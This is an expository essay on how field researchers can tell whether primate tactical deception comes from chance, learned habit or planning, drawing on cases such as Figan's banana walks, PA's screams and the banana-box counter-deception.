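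Animals may also change their methods when a target catches on. The olive baboon who stole the antelope tried again when the same male made another kill. She groomed him as before, but this time he kept a hand on the carcass. She stopped grooming and chased his favourite female. He hesitated, then went to defend the female, and the groomer went back and took the meat. This is close to what Bennett asked for, which was the same result reached by different movements. Dennett also thought that the best sign of intelligence was a change of ploy in response to a counterploy. The second theft can't be explained by a habit of grooming before stealing, but the two thefts could still come from two separate habits. It would take a longer series of such adjustments to make that explanation implausible.

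Humphrey, another commentator, applied similar reasoning to a human, Fossey, whom he had seen build nests to get near the centre of a gorilla group. If somebody suggested that she was merely fidgeting under stress, he would answer that she never built nests in other situations of conflict, that she made fake belching sounds while building, as if to seem more harmless, and that other evidence showed she understood deception. Only the last point depends on knowing that she was human. An observer could look for the other two in gorillas, but neither appears in the records of Q.

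### Success at the first attempt

The anthropologist Suzanne Chevalier-Skolnikoff based her classification on solutions that work the first time, since these can't be the product of long practice, as tailored behaviour can. She adapted a model from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, using the last four of the six stages he described in human infants' development over their first two years.

At stage 3 an infant uses a single action on a single object or person to repeat an event it first produced by accident. Chevalier-Skolnikoff equated this with learning from reward, as in the habit explanation of ME's stare. At stage 4 the infant relates two objects or people to each other, acts intentionally, and treats others as causes of change. She assigned Altmann's yellow baboons, which turn their backs to keep choice food out of sight, to this stage. They may be deliberately avoiding an interaction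 without any idea of what another baboon can see.

At stage 5 the infant repeats an act with variations to see what happens, and so learns to use one thing to change another. She thought most deceptions that use a third animal as a tool probably belong here, although Whiten and Byrne had found it natural to regard these as the most demanding. At stage 6, insight, the infant solves a problem correctly on the first try by combining ideas in its head. It connects the elements because of what they are like, rather than because of how often they have occurred together, as at earlier stages.

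She assigned each record to a stage by looking for features typical of that stage in the narrative. Her stage 6 column has about two dozen entries, five from monkeys and the rest from chimpanzees. It includes ME's stare, Kummer's female, Dandy, Luit and both animals in the banana-box incident described below. She counted Q's nest-building as a displacement activity, an irrelevant act that an animal performs when two impulses conflict.

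Chevalier-Skolnikoff called this sorting provisional because an animal can arrive at the same trick in three ways. It might first perform the trick by chance and repeat it because it worked (stage 3), find it by deliberate trial and error while trying to deceive (stage 5), or work it out beforehand (stage 6). The finished act could look identical in all three cases, and the records mostly describe the finished act.

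Two of her stage 6 entries are doubtful. One is Figan, the chimpanzee who led others away from the bananas and came back alone. Goodall had allowed that the first occasion may have been a coincidence, which makes the case a candidate for stage 3. The other is record 77, a baboon that led others away and later returned. Whiten and Byrne were unsure that the leading away was deceptive. Her definition of stage 6 requires a correct solution on the first try, but hardly any records included the first try, so she seems to have assigned them to that stage because they looked insightful.

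A first success could be luck even if an observer saw it, and the absence of one is weak evidence against planning. An animal at stage 5 tries to bring about an effect and may fail several times before it succeeds. Once it finds an act that works, it can choose that act because it expects the effect, which is all that planned deception requires. Varied failures followed by a success may even be better evidence of a goal than one lucky success.

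Chevalier-Skolnikoff proposed checking the classification by following many animals from infancy to see at what stage each kind of deception appears. When she tried this with a fairly small sample, apes showed deception that she presumed to be insightful only after their behaviour in other domains had reached stage 6. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the deceptive act alone, but it shows what an ape could do rather than how it acquired a particular trick.

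She also suggested interpreting ambiguous acts by the most common mechanism in the animal's species and age group. That is reasonable for guessing about one act, but it would be a mistake to compare species using acts sorted this way. Ambiguous chimpanzee records would tend to be attributed to insight and ambiguous monkey records to simpler learning, so the comparison would reproduce a difference that was assumed when the records were sorted.

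### The absence of a plausible history of reward

If nobody saw the first attempt, an observer can still ask whether the animal could have learned the trick by being rewarded for it. Whiten and Byrne asked contributors this question in their new questionnaire. In effect, a record would count as evidence against habit only when someone who knew the animals could not give a believable account of how they might have learned it.

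This test is hard to pass, as one of the authors' own baboon records shows. In record 71 an adult female, ML, was feeding where the turf had come loose. A young juvenile, PA, approached and screamed, although ML had not threatened PA. JG, the group's only adult male, ran towards them, ML retreated, and PA fed in her place. The same thing happened two minutes later and again five minutes after that, when JG chased ML for 20 metres and lunged as though to bite her. In the three records of this kind, PA screamed only when helpers were near enough to come but out of sight, and left the food alone until they had driven the owner away.

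It is easy to imagine how PA could have learned this, even though it looks clever and is well tailored, being used only on helpers who can't see. Juveniles do get threatened near food. If PA had once screamed at a real threat, and an adult had come and driven the feeder off, the scream would have got PA the food. Screaming in full view of the adult male would have brought nothing when there was no attack to see, so PA could have learned to scream only when he was out of sight. The record therefore fails the test, even though nobody knows whether any of this happened.

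Some observers themselves suggested how an animal might have learned an act from experience. Rasmussen described KMO, an ageing yellow baboon who ranked eighth among 13 adult males. When a group of lower-ranking males challenged another male for a fertile female, KMO would join in at the back, then run off with her while her consort chased the male who had started the challenge. KMO spent more days with potentially fertile females than any male except the highest-ranking one. Rasmussen suggested that if KMO was using his allies deliberately, he may have learned from experience that he could often get away with the female while her consort was chasing another male.

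De Waal's account of a chimpanzee hiding a grin is harder to explain as a habit. The male was sitting with his back to a challenger when he heard hooting and bared his teeth, a sign of nervousness. He pushed his lips back over his teeth with his fingers three times before the grin stopped appearing, and only then turned round to bluff at his rival. If this was a habit, he must have moved his lips by hand before and gained by it. That could have happened by accident, but it is a less ordinary accident than a juvenile screaming near food.

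Whether a learning history seems plausible depends on what the person judging it can imagine and what they know about the animal. An inventive sceptic can nearly always construct one, and a failure to think of one may reflect ignorance. Heyes noted that free-living animals may also have long training histories, even though no experimenter arranged or recorded the trials. Baldwin wanted people to collect data on rewards and punishments to test such a history instead of just imagining it. He accepted that if learning then proved an inadequate explanation, cognitive explanations would become more credible.

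Whiten and Byrne's 1990 collection gave them more records to sort. Their 1992 comparison, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, divided records by the understanding they seemed to imply, not by whether the acts were learned or planned. PA could have learned through reward to scream only when the adult male couldn't see, and an ape might plan a deception without thinking about anyone's intentions. Byrne took up the problem of distinguishing psychological mechanisms in *What's the use of anecdotes?* (1997).

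### Counter-deception and the banana box

Whiten and Byrne wanted an example of deception that depended on predicting something the target had not yet done, and they thought Plooij's record 24, from the feeding station at Gombe in Tanzania, was one. A chimpanzee was alone there when someone opened a metal box of bananas from a distance. At that moment another chimpanzee appeared at the edge of the clearing. The first quickly closed the box, walked several metres away, sat down and looked around as if nothing had happened. The second left, but once out of sight he hid behind a tree and watched. When the first went back and opened the box, the second came out, took his place and ate the bananas.

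They offered this as a case of both novelty and counter-deception, a tactic that defeats another animal's deception. Chevalier-Skolnikoff thought counter-deception was strong evidence that observers were not reading too much into other cases in the same population, because an animal that understands how its own tricks work should be able to suspect them in others. Whiten and Byrne accepted this but noted that counter-deception may require another layer of thought. The second chimpanzee would have to consider what the first wanted him to believe, and memory may limit how many such layers an animal can handle.

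Bernstein asked why the second chimpanzee, evidently the dominant one, didn't open the box himself. Plooij explained that the staff strictly rationed the bananas, using remotely controlled boxes that opened on a schedule. To avoid fights, they didn't open a box while two chimpanzees were present. The dominant animal therefore couldn't get the food by driving the other away, only by using him, and this would work only if the other knew that food was coming and was hiding the fact.

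This answers Bernstein, but it also suggests how both chimpanzees could have acted from habit. If boxes opened only for lone chimpanzees, every visit was a chance to learn that seeming to leave was useful. A male who had wandered off on earlier days and come back to find a subordinate eating could have learned to wait nearby. The other chimpanzee might have kept his bananas before by closing the box when a rival came. Nobody reported either animal's earlier visits.

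Mitchell doubted that the record showed novelty at all. He did not see why the first chimpanzee's later behaviour was novel, unless "novel" meant only that it differed from what the chimpanzee had done before. He also did not see why the second chimpanzee had to be predicting anything about the first's mind. The second might have thought the first was behaving oddly and waited to see what he would do.

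Mitchell's criticism of the word is fair. An animal may have learned an act in similar situations even if the act differs from its previous ones, and the record can show only that difference. His other suggestion, that the second chimpanzee was merely curious, explains less, because a merely curious chimpanzee had no reason to hide. The hiding makes sense if the second chimpanzee expected the first to behave differently when the first thought he was alone. The second may have learned to expect this without any theory about the other's mind, but he must have expected it.

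Some defences against deception are simpler still. A chimpanzee called Puist would sometimes hold out her hand to an opponent as if to make peace, then seize the opponent who took it. De Waal reported that low-ranking apes hesitated when she came near. One or two bad experiences would be enough to make them wary, so their hesitation is much weaker evidence that an act was worked out than hiding to watch is.

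Humphrey proposed looking instead at how animals react once they have been fooled. An animal that showed something like moral outrage, rather than ordinary anger at losing, would presumably have understood that another had deceived it. Whiten and Byrne pointed to a possible example, in which Plooij got rid of Pom, a young chimpanzee who kept grooming him, by staring into the distance until she walked off to look. She later came back, hit him on the head and ignored him for the rest of the day. But she may only have been annoyed at finding nothing there, and Humphrey conceded that nobody had established how to distinguish the two kinds of anger.

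The table sets each sign against the two explanations that a planner's defenders need to exclude.

| Sign | Against coincidence? | Against reinforced habit? |
|---|---|---|
| The act is rare | No | No |
| The context differs from the honest one | No | No, because learned responses generalise |
| The act comes at the right moment | Yes, if the observer knows the base rate | No |
| Tailoring to what the target can see or hear | Yes | Only if the act fits many different circumstances |
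| A new method when the target adapts | Yes, if it happens repeatedly | Yes, unless the animal learned each method separately |
| Success at the first attempt | No | Yes, if it really was the first |
| No plausible history of reward | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows the animal's history |
| Counter-deception | Usually, since it takes several fitting steps | Only if the animal had no chance to learn it |

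## Can an observer know that an act is happening for the first time?

Success at the first attempt is evidence against habit only if the attempt really was the first, and field observers can seldom be sure of that. Figan's walk away from the bananas (record 87) is one of the few cases in which they may have seen a trick used for the first time.

### Figan's first walk

Goodall acknowledged that when Figan first led the others away and came back alone, it may have been a coincidence. He could have left because he was thirsty or tired of waiting, and his companions could have found something else to do. But he did the same thing repeatedly, and it is very hard to believe that he happened to wander off each time.

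But habit could also explain the repeated walks. If the first walk was an accident, it ended with Figan eating bananas in peace, the kind of reward that would make him walk off again. The habit and planning explanations differ only about the first occasion, which is the one Goodall was unsure about.

The single incident in record 77 left it in doubt whether leading others away served to deceive them. Whiten and Byrne thought that repeated use of the tactic, by Figan and by chimpanzees that Emil Menzel had studied, made this clear. They did not claim that repetition showed how Figan had acquired the tactic.

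Whiten and Byrne also described what a better record would contain. Leading others away and coming back without them are separate goals, and an animal could adjust to its companions in pursuing each. A better record might show that Figan waited to leave until the others were losing interest in the bananas, stayed away until they were busy with something else, or delayed his return if one of them looked likely to come too. Whiten and Byrne knew of no published record with this much detail. Without it, Bennett saw no reason to credit such an animal with knowing more than that others go where it goes.

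A series of detailed records would also show whether Figan's method changed. Perhaps some companions followed him back on the early walks, and he later learned to wait until they had settled. That would suggest he learned from experience, but it would not rule out a plan. Deliberate trial and error, one of the stages that Chevalier-Skolnikoff took from Piaget, also begins with failures.

### Dennett's argument

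Dennett thought that the difficulty in Figan's case was general. In his commentary, he asks readers to suppose that an animal really has invented a deceptive trick that works perfectly the first time, and then considers what an observer would see.

The agent will use the trick again, and if the target never catches on, the observer will see a fixed routine that looks like a useful habit.

The target might instead try a countermeasure; for example, one of Figan's companions might stay behind with the bananas. If the countermeasure fails, the target again looks dull and the trick again looks like a habit. If it works and the agent keeps using the trick, the agent looks stupid. If the agent notices and changes its approach, it stops using the trick that caught the observer's attention. The trick then appears in the field notes only once or twice, and nobody can distinguish it from a lucky accident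 that the agent never noticed.

If both animals are clever, they may enter an arms race in which each counters the other's tricks. Dennett expected such races to be short, because animals that clever should already have used up most of the opportunities. Most of the time, deception would be rare, since a trick works on a wary target only if the agent seldom uses it. An observer would then see animals that usually trust one another and occasionally deceive, at about the rate expected by chance.

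Dennett summed up the result as "Once or twice is dumb luck; many times is boring habit". No rate in between clearly counts as creative intelligence. He did not conclude that creative intelligence doesn't exist, because the same reasoning would prove that natural selection never produces an adaptation. The first appearance of a useful variant would be luck, and its preservation would add nothing new. Biologists do not accept that conclusion, so the fault must lie in the test.

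Dennett's remedy was to look at how an animal's behaviour changes over a long period. If an agent adjusts its ploys to the target's counterploys, or saves them for when the target is off guard, an observer has reason to think that even its rare attempts are intelligent. He also expected the history of an intelligent animal to include false starts, bad luck and bad ideas. He thought no record could rule out every sceptical reinterpretation, partly because calling an animal intelligent evaluates it as well as describing it.

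The argument seems right about rates. Its claim that rare deception would look like chance is weaker, because the timing of the acts is also evidence. Suppose that a target is off guard a tenth of the time, and that an observer records ten deceptions in a year, eight of them while the target is off guard. If the deceptions were random, eight or more would fall at those moments in fewer than one in a million such years. An observer can therefore rule out chance even when deception is rare, provided that somebody has recorded the target's alertness throughout. Timing is weaker evidence against habit, since an animal whose deceptions failed whenever the target was watching would learn the same timing. Changes of tactic are better evidence against habit, because each new tactic would need its own history of reward.

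However, an observer has to see those changes in order. A researcher who arrives in the middle of an arms race may record the agent's fourth ploy without the counterploy that prompted it, and would have no reason to think the ploy was a response to anything. Goodall's account suggests that Figan's companions, by contrast, kept following him. By Dennett's reasoning, that makes them look less clever, so Figan's success is less impressive.

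### One event or many?

Carolyn Ristau of Rockefeller University adopted an idea from Dennett's earlier work, that the mark of intelligence will most probably be a unique event. A repeated act often shows that an animal can learn, which she thought important but less revealing. Mitchell added that a truly creative deceiver might keep inventing new tricks to avoid being caught, so each of its best tricks might occur only once.

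Whiten and Byrne had said nearly the reverse in their article, writing that surely only the classes of deception that occur more than once "will ultimately be of interest".

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Whiten and Byrne wanted a class of deception to recur, and Mitchell's creative deceiver could distract its rivals many times without ever doing so in the same way. In their reply to the commentaries, Whiten and Byrne accepted Dennett's point that frequent use reassures an observer that the pattern is real but makes the act look less clever. They therefore said that they were looking for patterns in which the goals and tactics recur but the movements differ each time.

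They hoped to find such patterns by pooling reports from many observers, but Dennett's remedy requires seeing the same animal change its ploy. Reports of ten baboons in ten troops, each using one ploy, don't show this. The ten may have learned their ploys from similar experiences, as juveniles that scream near food probably do.

Howard Rachlin, a behaviourist psychologist at Stony Brook, had a different objection to relying on single events. He cited the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that it is impossible to obey a rule only once. Someone who has never heard of chess may push a bishop diagonally across a board without following the rule for bishops, because following a rule takes a practice of doing so. Rachlin held that an animal's beliefs are found in its past and present behaviour, and that we need not look for them inside its head. On this view, one stare across a valley cannot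 show that ME had a policy of distracting his pursuers.

This is a good objection to crediting an animal with a general rule on the strength of one act, but it is less convincing against crediting it with a plan for a single occasion. A prisoner may escape only once, yet we infer that he planned it from what he did beforehand, such as saving sheets to make a rope. So even when an act has no precedent, the evidence for a plan may lie in a longer stretch of behaviour, as Rachlin says.

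### The animal's biography

Mitchell wanted that longer stretch to include the animal's development. He argued that an act guided by ideas about another animal's mind often looks just like one guided by something simpler, so the evidence must come from outside the act. An observer needs to know what the deceiver could have known, which requires an account of how minds develop in the species, and perhaps in the individual. Mitchell noted that in 1894 Lloyd Morgan had called for watching animals develop, to correct the reliance on anecdotes of George Romanes, a Victorian writer on animal intelligence. He complained that Whiten and Byrne recognised the need for this history but interpreted several records without it, including Kummer's record of the female behind the rock.

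Plooij explained that he had copied the trick he played on Pom after watching Pom's mother play it on another chimpanzee, Flint. Anyone who had seen only his stare into the distance, without knowing this history, might have credited him with sudden insight. Although the act may well have been new to Plooij, Pom's mother had already done it at Gombe. A chimpanzee that did the same could not tell observers where it had got the idea.

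The dispute over the gorilla Q raises the same question. Humphrey doubted Fossey's account of Q's fake nests partly because Fossey built such nests herself. Whiten and Byrne replied that this was irrelevant unless someone could show that she had not learned to do so from a gorilla. They were partly joking, but nobody had recorded whether Fossey or the gorillas built fake nests first.

Gordon Burghardt, who worked on animal behaviour at the University of Tennessee, asked how much of an animal's past an observer needs to know, but did not say how much would be enough. His twin daughters had behaved in their second year in ways that fitted several of Whiten and Byrne's classes, and he knew much more about their past than the contributors knew about their monkeys.

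People on both sides of the argument wanted more data on the animals' histories, but they expected it to show different things. Baldwin thought that past rewards and punishments might explain much of the deception. Dunbar thought that a simple mechanical explanation is easy to give for one interaction but harder to defend once an observer knows the animals' relationship.

Shirley Strum proposed a method she called the extended case history, in which observers would follow one animal from a well-studied population all day, every day, for at least three months and if possible for a year or more. She had tried this for a month about ten years earlier, and found that interactions built up over weeks, and perhaps over months or years. She also found that the moment when an animal learns something passes quickly. A researcher who samples behaviour at intervals will probably miss it, and has to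 infer learning by comparing the animal's past and present behaviour.

Whiten and Byrne called this one of the most exciting ideas to come out of the commentaries, though they warned that it would take enormous effort. They thought that only a developmental case study could be sure of recording the first use of a tactic, and they asked who would be the first to try one with a wild primate. A study that began with an adult would miss the years in which the animal could have learned the tactic. Even if an observer saw every act for three months, that would be only 2.5% of the life of a ten-year-old baboon.

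### How many earlier attempts could go unseen?

An animal may have tried a trick many times before observers first see it. Suppose that observers see 5% of its attempts, and that they are equally likely to see each one, independently of the others. The 5% is illustrative and doesn't come from a field study. If the animal has already made ten attempts, the chance that observers missed all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance is about 36% for 20 attempts and about 5% for 59. The table gives the chance of missing every earlier attempt at this and two higher levels of coverage.

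| Earlier attempts | Observers see 5% | Observers see 25% | Observers see 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 42% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 59 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

So observers who see 5% of attempts and have never seen the trick before can be fairly confident that the animal hasn't tried it 59 times, but not that it hasn't tried it ten times. This makes habit hard to rule out, because a habit may need very little practice. One walk that happened to end with a private meal might have been enough for Figan. Even if observers saw half of all attempts, they would miss a single earlier success half the time.

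An observed use seems less likely to be the first if the animal keeps using the trick. Observers who see 5% of its uses will eventually see one, but the first one they see has only a 5% chance of being the animal's first. On average, the animal will have used the trick 19 times before that.

Real attempts are not independent, which usually makes a first occurrence even harder to identify. A young baboon might discover a trick in play and try it ten times in one afternoon. A single gap in observation could then hide all ten attempts, so the chance of missing them all is 95%, rather than the 60% for independent attempts. Deceptions are also easier to miss than most behaviour, especially when they consist of keeping quiet or out of sight. Failed attempts may be the hardest to notice. If a baboon stares across a valley and its pursuer takes no notice, an observer will probably record only a chase.

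Observers see much more at some sites. At Gombe the bananas came from people, so somebody was probably present most times Figan could have used his trick to get one. Goodall's team therefore had better reason than most observers to think they had seen his first walk. But they could not have known whether he had ever drawn companions away from a fruit tree in the forest. If he had, he could have learned the tactic there and generalised it to the feeding station.

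### When do researchers call a behaviour new?

Biologists who study innovation in animals face the same problem for every kind of behaviour, from feeding to play. An influential 2003 definition by Simon Reader and Kevin Laland describes innovation as a process that produces new or modified learned behaviour and introduces it into a population's repertoire. To apply this definition, a researcher has to see the behaviour's first occurrence in the population.

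Ramsey, Bastian and van Schaik (2007), in *Animal innovation defined and operationalized*, argued that this standard makes innovation nearly impossible to study in the wild. The number of innovations researchers find depends on the population's size and how long they have watched it. Most long-term studies will witness the origin of a few innovations at best, and these may not be typical.

Ramsey and colleagues defined innovation at the level of the individual animal. On their account, innovation gives an animal a new learned behaviour that neither copying others nor "environmental induction" fully explains. Environmental induction means, roughly, that the surroundings draw out the behaviour without much contribution from the animal. A behaviour is novel if that individual has never shown it before, even if others in the population have. Plooij's stare at Gombe would be novel for him but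 not much of an innovation, since he copied it. Ramsey and colleagues treated innovation, social learning and environmental induction as the corners of a triangle, with most real cases somewhere inside. They accepted that any line between innovative and other behaviour is partly arbitrary, but thought researchers could still compare populations if they all drew the line by the same explicit rules.

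Since observers rarely see a first occurrence, Ramsey and colleagues suggested inferring innovation from four kinds of evidence:

- how common the behaviour is in different places, within the local population and in each individual;
- what the behaviour is like, including its social role, its context and its similarity to other behaviours;
- how its occurrence changes over time;
- whether captive animals show it, spontaneously or when experimenters induce it.

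They arranged these into a key, a series of either-or questions for judging whether a behaviour seen in the field is likely to be an innovation. The key doesn't require years of observation at one site, but it generally requires information from several populations of the species. They applied the criteria to wild orangutans in Borneo in a companion paper.

This is a sensible way to find out whether a behaviour entered a population by invention, but it is less useful for deciding whether a deception was a habit or a plan. Suppose a baboon once misled a pursuer by accident and kept doing it because it worked. The behaviour was learned, new to that baboon and not copied, so it would seem to qualify as an innovation. A deception that the baboon had planned would also qualify. *Animal innovation defined and operationalized* sets apart inventions, which it describes as rarer, more novel and more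 dependent on thought than other innovations, but it treats the difference as one of degree.

First occurrences of deception are harder still to identify, because the definition of tactical deception requires an act from the animal's normal repertoire. A list of behaviours would already include "stands on hind legs and stares" long before ME put the stare to a new use, stopping an attack. A researcher looking for first occurrences of deception would have to make a far longer list, recording each act together with the situations in which each animal had used it.

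Other researchers disputed the definition itself. Rendell, Hoppitt and Kendal (2007), in *Is all learning innovation?*, welcomed the attempt to define innovation but thought the definition was too broad in some areas and too narrow in others. Another commentary, *The animal variations* (2007), objected to leaving social learning out of the process of innovation, because this division does not match what is known about how animals acquire new variants of behaviour. For example, a young baboon that watched an adult distract a pursuer and then adapted the trick to a different sort of threat would be neither simply copying nor simply inventing.

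Observers can sometimes rule out copying more easily than learning from reward. Ramsey and colleagues report Reader's count of 606 cases of innovation in nonhuman primates, of which only 16% had spread to at least one other individual. If observers know a group well and have seen a trick in only one member, that animal probably didn't learn the trick by watching the others, but it could still have learned it from its own successes.

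A long study of one population comes closer to what Whiten and Byrne had in mind. Susan Perry, an anthropologist at UCLA, has spent many years watching white-faced capuchins, monkeys of Central and South America. In an interview with the Leakey Foundation, she said that it took a few months before she felt she had grasped their full repertoire, and that she kept adding new behaviours throughout the first year. A behaviour she first recorded that year could therefore have already been common among the monkeys. She also said that capuchins invent things all the time, so the list can never be complete.

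A long-running study can reduce this problem by treating its early years as a baseline and counting as new only behaviour first seen afterwards. With the same 5% coverage and a five-year baseline, observers would have about a 5% chance of missing every use of a trick that a monkey used once a month, or 60 times in all. If the monkey used it once a year, or five times in all, the chance would be about 77%. A baseline therefore works well for common behaviour but badly for the rare acts that interest deception researchers.

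In *Older, sociable capuchins (Cebus capucinus) invent more social behaviors*, Perry, Barrett and Godoy (2017) noted that it is difficult to identify which behaviours are new. They found that older, more sociable monkeys invented more new social behaviours, while younger monkeys innovated more in other contexts. According to ENN's *UCLA research reveals how new behaviors appear and spread among capuchin monkeys*, many of the social inventions seem to work as tests of friendship or as displays against enemies. One monkey's habit of pushing its fingers deep into a friend's eye sockets spread to others in the group. Another monkey used parts of her ally's body to hit their common enemy, but no others copied her.

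None of these examples involves deception, which may follow a different pattern. But if deception resembles other social inventions, new tricks should come mostly from older animals, which have had the most years to practise them unseen.

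## Does use in a new situation rule out a learned habit?

Observers can seldom be sure they are seeing an animal's first attempt at a trick, but they can sometimes see it use the trick in a new situation. This is evidence against habit only if a learned response would not have generalized to that situation. More than one explanation fits the case of the young baboon PA, who got food by screaming until the adult male JG drove a feeding female away.

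### PA's three screams

PA screamed three times in about seven minutes, although the female, ML, had made no threat. The first scream matters most because, whatever caused it, JG came running and PA got to feed. By the second scream, PA could have been repeating something that had been rewarded two minutes earlier.

Whiten and Byrne thought that PA was taking into account how JG would judge the scene. In all three records of PA, it screamed only when helpers were near but out of sight, and it kept up the appearance of a victim by leaving the food alone until the feeder had gone. Chevalier-Skolnikoff, who had attributed ME's stare to insight, classed all three records as ambiguous.

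Baldwin's steps for learning to deceive are easy to apply to PA. An early scream, at a real or imagined threat, happens to bring a male who drives the feeding adult off. The juvenile gets the food and escapes a frightening adult, and Baldwin counted escape as a reward too. It then generalises and starts to scream at other patches, near other feeding adults, and near adults who have not moved.

Shaping would then refine the habit. If screaming is rewarded only when the male hasn't seen what happened, his absence from view becomes what Baldwin called a discriminative stimulus, a cue that was present when the response was rewarded before. PA might not have needed the accident, since Baldwin thought primates could learn many or all of these tricks by watching others.

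### How much would PA have had to learn?

The habit explanation requires only a modest history of reward. If an adult threatened a juvenile near food once a week, and one time in four the juvenile's screams brought a helper who drove the adult off, the juvenile would be rewarded 13 times a year for screaming near food without deceiving anyone. These rates are illustrative, as nobody measured them for PA. Most tactical deceptions probably have a similar history, because the deceiver borrows an act that works when used honestly.

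Whiten and Byrne took simple learning as their default, so they would not have objected to this in principle. Mitchell thought that records involving a third animal, as PA's do, were especially likely to be explained without assuming that the deceiver had ideas about anyone's beliefs.

PA's apparent selectivity is harder to explain as a habit, since PA would have had to learn when not to scream. But three records are weak evidence that PA was selective. If helpers were nearby and out of sight on half the occasions when PA met a feeding adult, there would be a one in eight chance of all three records fitting the pattern by coincidence. Observers are also more likely to notice a scream that succeeds.

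PA may also have been frightened. A juvenile that adults have often threatened near food could feel safe beside ML while JG is in view, and scream out of real fear once he is gone. Fear would also explain why PA approached ML tentatively and left her food alone until she had gone. But if fear was the cause, PA should have screamed at least as readily when no helper was within earshot. Whiten and Byrne's summary implies that PA did not, but they don't report how often PA met a feeding adult with no helper near.

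If PA planned the scream, it would only have to know that screams bring adults and that those adults chase off whoever is near the screamer. It could have learned both facts from honest screams and put them together on seeing ML with the food. Planning would therefore also depend on past experience. Bennett similarly argued that before crediting an animal with beliefs about another animal's mind, we need evidence that it has had opportunities to learn that those beliefs are true.

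In PA's case, the experience needed to train a habit is largely the same as the experience needed to plan the deception. A year of honest screams could provide both, so even a complete diary of PA's infancy might not show whether PA acted from habit or from a plan.

The explanations differ in what they predict PA would do when only some of the circumstances that usually occur together are present. The table gives these predictions for PA's first encounter with each situation.

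| Situation | If PA has a habit of screaming near feeders when no male is in view | If PA plans to have the feeder driven off |
|---|---|---|
| JG is in view but has his back turned | No scream | Scream |
| The only adult within earshot ranks below ML | Scream | No scream |
| PA has just eaten its fill | Scream | No scream |
| ML has something other than food that PA wants | Depends on how far the habit has spread | Scream |

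None of the three records describes PA in these situations. The case of the well-fed juvenile resembles a test that psychologists use on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, reduce its appetite for that food, and see whether it keeps pressing. If it immediately presses less, before it can learn that pressing now brings something unwelcome, it was pressing at least partly because it expected the food.

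### How far can a habit spread?

The last row of the table depends on how new the situation is to PA. An animal may use a familiar act in a slightly different place, use it in a different kind of situation, or combine familiar acts in a new way. Generalisation explains some of these cases much better than others.

If PA screamed on another hillside, or beside another female, the situation would be only slightly different, and we would expect a habit to carry over. A pigeon that has got grain by pecking a yellow disc will also peck an orange one, though it responds less the further the colour is from yellow. So this kind of newness is not evidence against habit.

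Byrne (2018) describes a young monkey whose scream brings its mother, rather than an adult male, to displace a feeding animal that she outranks. If Byrne was describing one of PA's other two records, PA used the same scream on at least two helpers. This is still a small extension, because both are adults who come when PA screams.

It is harder to judge whether a situation is of a different kind. If PA had only ever screamed near food, and then screamed beside a mother to get at her infant, an observer who sorts situations by their purpose would call the second situation new. But a baboon might see both as cases of an adult keeping something the baboon wants. Similarly, if staring had once ended rough play, ME might see a charge by angry adults as a different kind of trouble or as more of the same.

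To settle this, a researcher would have to find out which situations baboons treat as alike, for example by rewarding an act in one and seeing where else it appears. Otherwise a sceptic can explain any result by saying that the situations were similar if the act spreads and different if it doesn't.

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, criticised a related argument in the debate over whether animals attribute mental states to one another (mindreading). Sceptics hold that the experiments do not support mindreading as long as someone can offer another explanation of the results. Halina replied that data that merely fit a rival explanation do not severely test it. A severe test is one that an explanation would probably fail if it were false.

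PA's three screams fit Baldwin's steps, but they are not a severe test of that account, because they could easily have looked the same if PA had been planning. This is a good reason not to treat the habit explanation as established, but it is not evidence for the planning explanation, which has not been severely tested either.

New combinations of acts are the hardest for generalisation to explain. Strum's olive baboon already knew how to chase and how to grab food before she chased a male's favourite female and doubled back for his meat. Generalisation may explain why each act appeared, but not why the acts came in that order. Learning theorists usually explain sequences by chaining, in which an animal learns the act that brings the reward, then the act that makes that one possible, and so on backwards. Chaining requires the animal to have performed the parts of the sequence and benefited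 from them.

An animal that picked three different acts at random from a repertoire of ten would produce any particular sequence on average once in 720 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation if the acts are independent. But circumstances prompt most acts, which makes some sequences much more likely. Thwarted monkeys often attack a bystander, which ethologists call redirected aggression, and a baboon that sees unguarded meat will probably take it. Strum's female could have done both on impulse, in the right order, without intending the first to lead to the second. A new combination is therefore good evidence against habit only if ordinary impulses would not have produced the same sequence.

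### Why a wholly new act would prove nothing

Bennett warns against relying on radical newness. So even if newer acts are harder to explain as habits, an act with no connection to the animal's past may not be the best evidence of planning.

Suppose that PA had turned three somersaults instead of screaming, and ML had fled. Neither a history of reward nor anything PA knew about baboons would explain the somersaults, and PA would have succeeded by luck.

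A new combination of familiar acts can still be evidence against a learned habit, because the animal may have learned separately what each act does. The observer needs to see an act that has never been rewarded in that kind of situation, performed by an animal that has had every chance to learn the facts that make the act work.

Bennett's own test is whether an animal reaches one kind of result by many movements, in response to many different clues. This test does not depend on newness and can use repeated acts, so the observer no longer has to choose between a single act that may be luck and a repeated one that may be habit.

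PA would do well on Bennett's test if it got rid of feeding animals by screaming for JG on one day, leading him to the patch on another, and provoking ML to threaten it in front of him on a third. The clues to JG's whereabouts might vary too, so that PA sometimes saw his back behind a rock, sometimes heard him grunt, and sometimes only remembered which way he had gone. The actual records describe only one movement, the scream, and don't show how PA knew that helpers were near, so they are very weak evidence by Bennett's standard.

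A sceptic could answer that PA had a separate habit for each pairing of clue and movement. Three clues and three movements make nine pairings, and each habit would need its own accident and reward unless it had generalised from another. Because habits can generalise, Bennett's test does not refute the habit explanation outright, but it can be used to measure how much learning the explanation has to assume, which is very little for PA's scream.

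### Should an act's origin decide whether it is intentional?

Heyes thought that researchers should not ask about learning histories when deciding whether an act counts as intentional. Her commentary on Whiten and Byrne proposes that researchers first pick out behaviour that people would ordinarily call mental, judging by how flexibly it changes with circumstances, and only then investigate what produces it.

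Her reason was that people assume flexible behaviour has a special kind of cause, a mind. She wanted to find out whether they are right, and a rule against calling conditioned acts intentional would prevent that. It also followed that Whiten and Byrne had no need to be wary of laboratory studies, where the animals usually have long training histories.

Whiten and Byrne still preferred natural settings. They argued that laboratory conditioning teaches rules of the form "if this, then that", so it is especially likely to produce behaviour that looks intelligent even though the animal has no insight into why it works.

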